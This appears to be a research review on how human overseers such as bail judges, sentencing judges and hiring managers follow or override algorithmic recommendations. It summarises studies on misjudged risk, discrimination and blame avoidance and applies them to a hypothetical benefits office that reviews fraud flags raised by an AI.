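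Passing the test is weak evidence of accurate beliefs. The well-meaning overseer, for example, thinks that 64% of flags are correct when only 31% are. This overseer freezes every flagged claim and pays the rest, about 3% of which are fraudulent. Any threshold between 3% and 31% would justify those decisions, so the overseer passes the test despite the mistaken belief.

### Judges in New York

Rambachan applied the test to pretrial decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The study examines how well judges predict risk, not how they use AI recommendations. A court sees the outcome only if the judge releases the defendant, so the comparison is reversed. A misranking occurs when a group of released defendants misses court more often than a group of detained defendants could have.

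The recorded characteristics formed 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each, far too few to compare. Rambachan therefore trained a model to predict missed court dates among defendants whom other judges had released, and used it to sort defendants into ten bands of risk. The test compared released defendants in the five riskiest bands with detained defendants in the five safest. It covered the 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases.

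In Rambachan's 2022 working paper, the share of judges who failed depends a little on what may affect their thresholds:

| Allowed to affect the threshold | Judges who failed | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction limits the chance of wrongly failing even one of the 25 judges to 5%. With it, five to eight judges fail, so Rambachan concludes that at least 20% make systematic prediction mistakes. The last row has the most failures, which is a little odd because a threshold that can depend on more things should be easier to justify. This is probably because Rambachan had to build different risk bands for that version.

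The judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Rambachan measures this with odds. Suppose two types of defendant have a 20% and an 80% risk of missing court, but a judge believes the risks are 33% and 67%. The true odds of missing court are 16 times as high for the riskier type, but the judge thinks they are only four times as high. A judge who believed the risks were 43% and 75% would also think the odds were four times as high. The method can therefore show that a judge underestimates the difference between the two types, but not what risk the judge assigns to each.

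For each of these judges, the largest misranking involved defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands. At least three-quarters of these misrankings concerned Black defendants. The mistakes were therefore unevenly distributed, but this doesn't establish hostility, because each comparison is between defendants of the same race.

Rambachan also simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm. Replacing them only for the safest and riskiest defendants left the worst-case outcome unchanged or improved it by up to 20%. Replacing them for all defendants could make it up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight society gives to unnecessary detention. The judges may have known something useful about the defendants of intermediate risk.

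The benefits office could use its AI's scores as the risk bands. Suppose 20% of the low-scoring claims an overseer freezes are fraudulent, while at least 35% of the high-scoring claims the overseer pays are fraudulent. That overseer seems to trust the score too little. As with marginal tests, the office should compare flagged claims only with other flagged claims, and unflagged with unflagged, because a flag might change the overseer's threshold.

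### Judges and the algorithm they override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who did have an algorithm to oversee. The judges received a report on each defendant that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. The algorithm was a simple points system based on factors such as age and prior arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

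These figures are weak evidence of a judge's skill. A judge who wants to detain fewer people will override many recommendations to detain, even if they agree with the algorithm about who is riskiest. So Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimate what the rate of misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency would have released the same people, so any difference between the judge's actual misconduct rate and this estimate must come from ranking defendants differently.

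Suppose an overseer in the benefits office freezes 100 of 1,000 claims and 40 prove fraudulent. The right comparison is with the AI's 100 highest-scoring claims. If 50 of those are fraudulent, the overseer caught ten fewer frauds than they would have by following the AI's ranking. But the office doesn't know how many of the 100 highest-scoring claims were fraudulent, because the overseer paid some of them.

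### Extrapolating across overseers

If the office assigns claims quasi-randomly, it can use other overseers' results to estimate what the hit rate would be if every high-scoring claim were frozen. Suppose one colleague freezes 60% of the high-scoring claims they receive and has a hit rate of 58% on those, while another freezes 80% and has a hit rate of 54%. The hit rate falls by 4 points as the freeze rate rises by 20, so extending that trend to a freeze rate of 100% gives a hit rate of about 50%. With dozens of overseers, the office can fit a line through all their results and read off its value at 100%.

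Angelova and colleagues did this for 62 judges and 37,855 cases, repeating the calculation for different score cutoffs. If judges had released every defendant whom the algorithm recommended releasing, an estimated 13.8% would have committed misconduct (standard error 0.8 points). If they had released everyone, the estimate would have been 14.7% (standard error 1.0 points).

Like Rambachan's, this method allows judges to differ in skill. It assumes that the line continues in the same way up to 100%, which is plausible here because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line gave 13.5% for all defendants, fairly close to the straight-line estimate. Without the comparison between judges, the share who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

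At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points), and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random, although that figure is quite uncertain (standard error 14 points). When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm, 95% did worse.

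Overall, 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released committed misconduct, compared with an expected 14.7% if they had released everybody. This implies that the defendants they detained were less risky, on average, than those they released. Releasing everybody would still have increased the number of defendants who committed misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 in every 100, because judges released only 83% of defendants.

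The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to show reliably which judges outperform the algorithm. But there do seem to be lasting differences between judges, since results from the first half of a judge's cases helped predict results from the second half.

### What the judges added to the score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish private information, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's own fatigue. A judge who overrides an algorithm may be adding private information, noise, or both.

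To find out which, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They counted any judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm as high-skill, which is a generous definition. The two groups overrode recommendations about equally often and used the recorded data in similar ways. The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the data the algorithm used. If the judges had followed these predictions, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate. The high-skill judges actually did better than their predicted decisions and the low-skill judges did worse, which suggests that the groups differed in how they used other information.

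Some of that information was in the report. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct, such as posing a threat to others.

Low-skill judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually, a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 points, entirely because of low-skill judges. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants, then returned to normal by the fourth shift. The misconduct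 rate among released defendants hardly changed. A stereotype brought to mind by a frightening case might cause such a temporary drop, with equally real effects on non-white defendants, but a settled aim of detaining them would not come and go in this way.

The researchers also asked 28 of the judges how much various factors mattered in deciding whether to require money for release. High-skill judges were 19 percentage points less likely than low-skill judges to give above-median weight to demographic factors (standard error 9.8 points), mainly because they gave less weight to race. They also gave more weight than low-skill judges to mental health, drug problems and financial resources. With so few judges, these differences are only just distinguishable from chance.

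The survey doesn't show why race mattered to the judges who rated it as important. They may have disliked Black defendants or thought they were riskier. They may also have been trying to make up for unfair treatment by the police, since they were asked how much weight they gave to race but not in which direction. A judge who deliberately discriminated also might not have admitted it to researchers.

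### Noise, wrong beliefs or targeting

An overseer with poor results may be inconsistent, mistaken or pursuing some other aim. The office might try to tell these apart by measuring the losses separately for each district. This does help to detect one pattern. Suppose the AI's scores are accurate, and an overseer agrees with its ranking but uses a lower threshold for the south. The overseer freezes 200 claims altogether, and the AI would have frozen the same number with one threshold for both districts:

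| Chance of fraud | Claims in each district | Overseer freezes, north | Overseer freezes, south | AI freezes, each district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Frauds caught | | 30 | 65 | 50 |

The overseer catches 95 frauds and the AI would have caught 100, but the overseer does as well as the AI within each district. The AI's 50 highest-scoring northern claims contain 30 frauds and its 150 highest-scoring southern claims contain 65, the same numbers the overseer caught. A loss that appears only when the districts are combined suggests that the overseer applies different thresholds to them. The cause could be dislike or a wrong belief that southern claims are all riskier than their scores indicate.

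Angelova and colleagues made similar comparisons within subgroups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, and in every subgroup at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. So different thresholds for these groups can't be the main reason for the judges' poor results. The judges may still have had different thresholds, because a comparison at the same release rate within a group does not measure how strict a judge is towards that group.

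Losses within a group are harder to interpret. Suppose the overseer freezes 100 claims in each district, where the AI's top 100 would have contained 50 frauds, and catches 48 frauds in the north but only 35 in the south. Several causes could each account for all 15 frauds missed in the south. The overseer might be targeting one southern neighbourhood because of a grudge, freezing claims from there regardless of risk. Southern claims might be handwritten, so that the overseer misreads more of them. Or the overseer might think that a missing document suggests fraud, when southerners lack it because they live further from the office that issues it.

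If overseers consistently target a group, a model that predicts their decisions should reflect it. Among the low-skill judges, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm. Their predictable use of the recorded data and the rest of the report, including race and homelessness, explained only about 1.0 point of this. Most of the loss therefore probably has a cause other than consistent targeting of Black or homeless defendants. However, the estimate is imprecise, and because the model pools the low-skill judges, it could miss targeting if different judges had different targets.

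### Aims that the outcome leaves out

Bail suits this comparison unusually well because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, and when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society. Most overseers have less narrowly defined jobs. If the benefits office allows for hardship, an overseer might reasonably pay a suspicious claim from a family with no money for food and freeze a slightly less suspicious one from somebody with savings. This overseer would look incompetent if judged only by the number of frauds caught.

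In Virginia, for example, judges have received a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies since the early 2000s. A low score brings a recommendation to avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges departed from these recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. In particular, they were lenient towards young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. According to the 2019 version of the paper, the incarceration rate for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have risen by 15 if judges had always complied.

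Judges have long sentenced young people more leniently, because many people consider them less culpable. Researchers could easily mistake this lenience for a failure to understand that young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may therefore have overestimated judges' prediction errors, and they expect the same reluctance to jail young people to influence bail decisions.

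But age cannot fully explain the bail results. Rambachan found that at least 20% of judges made mistakes even when thresholds could differ between younger and older defendants. Most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues also did worse than the algorithm within each age group. Mercy for other reasons, such as a defendant's care for a sick parent, could still matter, especially if nobody recorded those reasons.

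Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether judges departed from the score because they had better information about risk. They built an alternative risk score and found no evidence that it predicted the departures. This makes it less likely that judges were correcting the official score's mistakes, but a score based on court records can't include what a judge learned in the courtroom.

Judges' decisions also differed by race. Among defendants with the highest scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants jail or prison than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, later research by Ho found that when the AI recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges were more likely to deny it to Black offenders, who received jail terms about a month longer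 on average than similar white offenders.

Stevenson and Doleac mention that judges may trust a low-risk classification less when the defendant is Black. A racial gap in departures from the score could therefore reflect miscalibrated trust as well as taste-based discrimination.

### Overriding a hiring test

An employer that worries about a hidden aim can sometimes measure it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating.

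Data on 91,000 hires by 445 managers showed that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Early departures were costly for the firms, because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training.

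The managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and they found no sign that exceptions improved it. This makes it less likely that the managers were pursuing that legitimate aim, at least in the firms that recorded output.

The result assumes that managers passed over green applicants rather than being turned down by them. Hoffman and colleagues did not observe job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result also assumes that managers who made many exceptions had applicants of similar quality to those of other managers, including in ways the test didn't capture. Otherwise, a manager with unusually weak green applicants might have been right to choose a yellow one.

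Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are "biased or mistaken", but their evidence doesn't separate bias from error. Managers who hire people who share their hobbies may be doing friends a favour, or may sincerely think such people make better workers.

### Records for each method

Beyond the basic records that hit-rate tests need, each method has requirements of its own:

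| Method | What the benefits office would need |
|---|---|
| Rambachan | Other recorded features of each claim; overseers with comparable claims but different freeze rates; preferably thousands of decisions per overseer; a list, fixed in advance, of what may affect the threshold |
| Angelova and colleagues | A detailed score for every claim; dozens of overseers with comparable claims, some of whom freeze nearly all the high-scoring ones; one agreed and measurable goal |
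| Stevenson and Doleac | The action that the rules would recommend without the AI; claimants' characteristics, including any that might inspire mercy |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Every option that was open to the overseer; each overseer's override rate; a second measure of success, to check for other aims |

If the office investigated a random sample of paid claims, it would not need Rambachan's lower limits or the extrapolation across overseers. It would still have to write down which aims overseers may pursue, preferably before looking at anyone's results.

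## Following the AI for cover or when it suits

An overseer can know exactly how reliable the AI is, have nothing against any group of claimants, and still freeze claims they think are probably honest. One reason is fear of blame. If an overseer pays a flagged claim that turns out to be a notorious fraud, people will ask why they ignored the warning. If they freeze an honest person's claim, they can point to the flag. Other overseers cite the AI when it supports what they already wanted to do, and ignore it otherwise. Both habits are easy to mistake for trust or distrust in the AI.

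### A recommendation without new information

People usually receive an algorithm's prediction and its recommendation together, so it's hard to tell which one affects them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky's bail courts. From March 2011, court officers there scored defendants with a fixed checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). They called 0–5 points low risk, 6–13 moderate and 14–24 high. The officers could tell the judge the risk level by phone, but not the score, and the judge then took a few minutes to decide whether to require money for release.

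In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, so a judge who already knew a defendant's risk level learned nothing new about the risk. If recommendations matter only because they inform people, judges' decisions should not have changed.

Albright's alternative is that a recommendation reduces what a mistake costs the judge. In the model, a judge requires money bail if

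*m* × *M* > *d* × *D*

Here *m* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and *M* is the damage this would do to the judge's reputation. The chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail is *d*, and *D* is how bad that would be for the judge. With *d* = 50%, *D* = 1 and *M* = 5, the judge requires money bail once *m* exceeds 10%. If the recommendation halves *M*, because the judge can say they followed the state's guidance, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

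Albright compared defendants just either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, where only those on the moderate side received the new recommendation. The boundary between low and moderate risk served as a check, because defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation. The table gives the extra share of defendants who got lenient bail (release without money) on the less risky side:

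| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The check matters because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates from the bottom row that judges were already using the level in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Making it compulsory could therefore account for up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. Since 16% of defendants just above the boundary got lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30–40% for marginal cases.

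Lenient bail also became about 15 percentage points more common, from a base of 66%, among people charged only with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. Judges probably didn't need a checklist to see that these defendants were low-risk.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing predictions. The evidence for why this happens is weaker, because nobody measured how much blame the judges expected. They may instead have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk is tolerable. Avoiding paperwork is an unlikely motive, because a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

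Albright relies on the model and on anecdotes to support the role of blame. In New York City, for example, judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail committed a deadly crime, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. In a separate version of the abstract, Albright is more cautious and mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

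### Judges facing re-election

If judges fear blame, their decisions should change when more people are watching. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this using competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

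Angelova and colleagues' data cover 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detaining 20% of defendants both for these 17 judges and for the rest, so the two groups had similar caseloads. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining.

Miscalibrated trust is a poor explanation for judges following the algorithm more often before elections, because a judge's opinion of it is unlikely to rise before each election and fall afterwards. But the judges may not have been using the algorithm as cover either. A judge who wants to look tough by detaining a few more people will probably start with the riskiest, who are mostly the people the algorithm recommends detaining. The judge would then follow more recommendations without paying more attention to them.

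Angelova and colleagues found in their earlier study that judges became harsher after a shocking local arrest. Albright suggests that fear of blame might also explain this. Publicity about a violent crime makes lenience riskier for a judge. But fear of blame alone doesn't explain why release rates fell so much more for non-white defendants, unless judges expected more blame for releasing them.

### What judges and court officers say they do

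For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges from four large American criminal courts and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Many feared the publicity if someone they released went on to hurt somebody, but they faced no similar scrutiny when they detained a person who posed little risk. Judges in one county spoke of a "newspaper rule" that a judge should avoid any decision that might be in the next day's paper.

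Risk scores gave judges some protection. One judge admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with a statement that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the judge's decisions. When a score was politically unhelpful, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

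Some judges used the scores selectively for reasons other than self-protection. One relied on the score mainly when there was no time to read the file. Another dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. The same judge overruled a low score for a defendant with a high-capacity gun magazine, which the tool didn't count. Both overrides may have been good decisions based on information missing from the score. The interviews show that judges use scores as cover, but not how often, and some judges may have been reluctant to admit it.

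Pretrial officers prepare the report that a judge reads, and in Virginia they can replace the algorithm's recommendation with their own. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial process, mostly in Virginia. One officer opposed bail for anyone charged with rape, even if the algorithm recommended release, in case the person was released and raped someone else. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," the officer said.

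So people can seek cover by overriding an algorithm as well as by following it, depending on which mistake they could be blamed for. In bail cases, that is usually releasing a defendant. In the benefits office, investigators examine every frozen claim and so discover those the overseer froze by mistake, but an honest claimant's lost month of income may never reach the news, whereas a large fraud might.

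### Advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following advice only when it matches a stereotype. Public administration researchers tested for it in experiments about judging teachers. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias, as participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

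The second experiment had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they found no such selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That's plausible, but the effect may just be weaker among professionals.

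Selective adherence can come from a belief as well as a preference. The earlier overseer who wrongly thought 30% of southern claims were fraudulent follows southern flags and overrides northern ones, because a southern flag seems to confirm an existing suspicion. An overseer who knows the true rate and wants to harm southerners could make the same decisions.

The overseer may also object to the AI itself. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates people who reject algorithms because they doubt the algorithms' ability from people who simply dislike choosing them. An overseer of the second kind might override good advice about any claimant, even with no view about the claimants themselves.

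### What each motive predicts

These motives should lead overseers to respond differently to their circumstances:

| Motive | Recommendations the overseer follows | Difference between groups | If public scrutiny rises | If following the AI becomes safer for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much trust in the AI | Both kinds | Only if trust differs by group | Little change | Little change |
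| Cover | Those that are riskier to override | Only if blame differs by group | Chooses whichever decision is easier to defend | Follows more |
| Wrong belief about a group | Those that fit the belief | Yes | Little change | Little change |
| Hostility to a group | Those that harm the group | Yes | Does less harm, or waits for the AI's support | Follows more harmful recommendations |
| Saving effort | Whichever take less work to follow | Only if the work differs by group | Perhaps takes more care | Little change |

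Real overseers will often have several of these motives at once. A hostile overseer who fears exposure may also seek cover by freezing southern claims only when the AI has flagged them. If the office then announces that nobody will face criticism for following a flag, a hostile overseer and a merely nervous one will both follow more flags, but the nervous one should do so in both districts and the hostile one mainly in the south.

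Even this comparison can mislead if blame differs by district. Suppose northerners complain loudly when the office freezes their claims and southerners rarely do. In the formula from the start of this report, the threshold is *b* / (*a* + *b* + *c*), where *b* is how bad freezing an honest claim is for the overseer. With *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, a *b* of 3 in the north gives a threshold of 50%, and a *b* of 1 in the south gives 25%. These thresholds match the earlier example of taste-based discrimination, although this overseer has no feelings about southerners and is only avoiding complaints. The office could fix this by making it easier for southerners to complain.

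If an overseer follows the AI more often as scrutiny rises, that is ambiguous too. They might have become more defensive, or they might be reading files more carefully, noticing more frauds and so following more correct flags. The office can't tell which unless it also checks whether decisions became more accurate.

### How a cover-seeking overseer passes a group test

Suppose each district sends in 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the AI flags 80 of the fraudulent claims and 180 of the honest ones. The office has told its overseers to freeze a claim only if the chance of fraud is at least 50%. One overseer knows that a flagged claim has a 31% chance of being fraudulent, but freezes every flagged claim anyway, because paying a fraudster the AI had flagged would be embarrassing.

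This overseer freezes 26% of claims in each district, with a hit rate of 31%, and the marginal claims are equally risky in both. Becker's test and the marginal test find no difference, and the robust outcome test gives no sign of discrimination. These results are correct, because the overseer treats both districts alike. But 360 honest people lose their money, and the overseer knew that most of the flagged people were honest.

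Outcome tests of this kind compare one group's threshold with another's, so they can't detect a threshold that is too low for everybody. The office has to compare the overseer's decisions with its own 50% rule to detect that. Even then, an overseer who wrongly believed that 64% of flags were correct would have the same record.

If overseers see a numerical score as well as the flag, the office can borrow part of Albright's method. Suppose the system flags claims with scores of 70 or more. Claims scoring 69 and 70 should carry nearly the same risk. If overseers freeze 15% of the claims at 69 but 70% of those at 70, the flag itself is affecting their decisions. They might be following it for cover, but they might also think that it carries information the score doesn't, or that the office wants them to obey it.

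### Logging judgments before and after the advice

More detailed records would help to separate these explanations. The most useful addition would be the overseer's own judgment, entered before the AI's recommendation appears. If an overseer had already decided to freeze a claim, the AI's flag can't have caused the decision, even if the overseer later cites it.

A probability is more informative than a yes or no. Suppose overseers record the chance of fraud before and after seeing a flag, and that the true figures are 10% and 31% in both districts:

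| Overseer | South: before, after | South: decision | North: before, after | North: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI too much | 10%, 64% | Freeze | 10%, 64% | Freeze |
| Wants cover | 10%, 31% | Freeze | 10%, 31% | Freeze |
| Has a wrong belief about the south | 30%, 63% | Freeze | 10%, 31% | Pay |
| Is hostile to southerners | 10%, 31% | Freeze | 10%, 31% | Pay |

The decisions alone would not distinguish trust from cover, or a wrong belief from hostility. The estimates do if people report them honestly, but not everyone will. Someone who wants cover won't write "31%" beside a decision to freeze if a manager may later read it, and a hostile overseer can write "63%" without believing it. Estimates that investigators later find to be far too high could therefore come from error, dishonesty, or the self-serving beliefs that a bonus can encourage.

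Recording a first judgment may also change the final one. Some overseers will be reluctant to contradict what they just wrote, so they may reject good advice. Others may try to guess the AI's recommendation to look competent in the log. The office could ask for first judgments on only a random sample of claims and check whether final decisions on those claims differ from decisions on the rest.

### What written reasons can hide

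Written reasons for overrides can reveal information that only the overseer had, such as a phone call that resolved a discrepancy, but they are also easy to invent. If an overseer says they froze an unflagged southern claim because of a missing document, the office should check whether they paid northern claims with the same document missing. If they did, the stated reason was not the whole explanation, though this wouldn't prove hostility.

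Requiring reasons only for overrides also makes it easier to follow the AI. In Virginia, officers must justify each formal override in writing, and under state guidelines they should override no more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that some officers got around the limit by leaving the recommendation in place and adding comments about aggravating or mitigating circumstances for the judge to read.

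One officer described altering borderline defendants' answers about employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new answers if that seemed legitimate. In the official record, such an officer appears to have followed the algorithm. A low override rate may therefore mean only that people disagree in ways the record doesn't show. To detect this, the office would have to keep every version of the information given to the AI, the name of whoever changed it, and any comments that accompanied the recommendation.

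The benefits office could reduce the pressure to follow flags by asking for reasons in a random sample of decisions, including those that agree with the AI. The form should be short, though a reason as brief as Kentucky's "flight risk" is probably not useful. The office should also record when it changes its rules on overrides, complaints or blame. If a change affects only some claims and the AI stays the same, the office can compare those claims with the others before and after the change, as Albright did.

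## Experiments that change the advice or the overseer's knowledge

An office that only observes its overseers has to guess why they decide as they do. It can learn more by randomly varying one thing, such as whether an overseer sees the AI's flag or knows how often the flags are wrong. If a coin toss determines who gets a table of error rates, the overseers who get it should on average be no more hostile, lazy or nervous than those who don't. If the two groups' later decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the table must have caused the difference.

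How much such an experiment reveals about motives depends on what the office changes. Giving the overseer correct error rates should change how likely they think fraud is, but not their threshold. Showing or hiding a flag can change both, because a flag gives the overseer information and, as Albright's Kentucky study suggests, an excuse.

### Hiring and lending professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run by European Commission researchers. The Commission hoped to find out whether to restrict "badly intentioned" use of AI or to help well-intentioned users.

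First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and said how much they would repay on a loan of 100 points that tripled to 300 once they received it. The researchers used these results to train two AIs for hiring and two for lending. In each pair, only the "generic" AI received the applicant's gender and nationality, while the "fair" AI received neither. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

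Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and retail banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic one. Before choosing, participants said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they favoured; 51% favoured men and 60% favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

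Participants without an AI chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. This preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, although in the more detailed analysis, this reversal appeared mainly among male participants. The generic AI also led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI did not remove German participants' preference for Germans.

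None of these effects came from blind obedience. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. That may be too strong, because stated preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups, as we would also expect if people mostly ignored the AI and chose as they would have without it.

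The same result is relevant to the worry that fair AI might help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a female applicant would produce 7 units of work and a male applicant 6, and the employer will hire the man unless the woman is at least 2 units better. With perfect estimates, the employer always hires the man. An employer who has to guess might estimate 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, and hire her. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that AI support strengthened people's preferences in this way, but people mostly ignored the AI, so it had little chance to do so.

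### Preferences or beliefs about performance?

Participants earned money from the applicants they chose. Those in human resources received 4 points for every correct sum by one of the people they hired, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers received whatever one of their borrowers repaid. So a participant who favoured men may have disliked women, or may just have expected men to add faster. The researchers asked which type of applicant participants would "favour", and either reason could lead to the same answer.

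The second possibility has some support. If participants in human resources had always followed the generic AI, their hires would have solved about 65 sums on average, compared with 61 if they had always followed the fair AI. Gender and nationality may therefore have helped predict performance among these applicants, in which case a participant could have favoured men simply to earn more. The difference may be exaggerated, though, because the applicants came from the same 528 people whose results the researchers had used to train the AIs.

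Accurate beliefs about performance can't fully explain the participants' choices. German participants tended to favour Germans and Italian participants Italians, although the payment rules were the same for both. Among participants without an AI, the regression estimates imply that Germans chose an Italian over a comparable German about 44% of the time, and Italians did so about 51% of the time. Since nationality can't have predicted performance in opposite directions for the two groups, at least one group must have been wrong about performance or cared about something else.

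After making their choices, participants answered questions about their beliefs. They said whether men or women were generally more honest, hard-working and reliable, and which performed better, then answered the same questions about Germans and Italians. On average, they rated the groups nearly equal. The researchers combined the answers into a measure of "prejudice", which did not significantly predict choices.

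These questions don't separate preferences from beliefs. Thinking that women are more reliable is different from expecting them to solve a particular number of sums correctly in five minutes. Participants could pick only one group or "equal", so they could not say how big a difference they expected. They earned nothing for accuracy, and by then they had choices to justify. The researchers would have needed to ask how many sums each group would solve, or how much it would repay, just as Bohren and colleagues asked about the number of correct answers in their hiring experiment.

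Participants also seem to have had little insight into the AI or their own use of it. Despite the warning, those given the generic AI rated it about as fair as others rated the fair AI. Participants who said they relied on the AI did not follow it significantly more often. The 13 participants interviewed generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An overseer who discriminates because they think their employer wants it might stop if the employer said it didn't.

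### Showing the advice in half the cases

Another kind of experiment measures the effect of the advice itself. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. There, a judge decides whether to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that uses age and criminal history, recommends one or the other. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the judge was randomly given a 50% chance of seeing the recommendation.

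The court can't observe how people who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation helps with this selective labels problem. Suppose the benefits office shows its flags in a random half of cases:

| Per 1,000 claims | Flag hidden | Flag shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims frozen | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Fraudulent claims frozen | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Fraudulent claims paid | unknown | unknown | −15 |

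Apart from chance differences, both halves contain the same number of fraudulent claims. If overseers freeze 15 more of them when they see the flag, they pay 15 fewer. The office can calculate this drop in fraudulent payments without knowing the total number of frauds.

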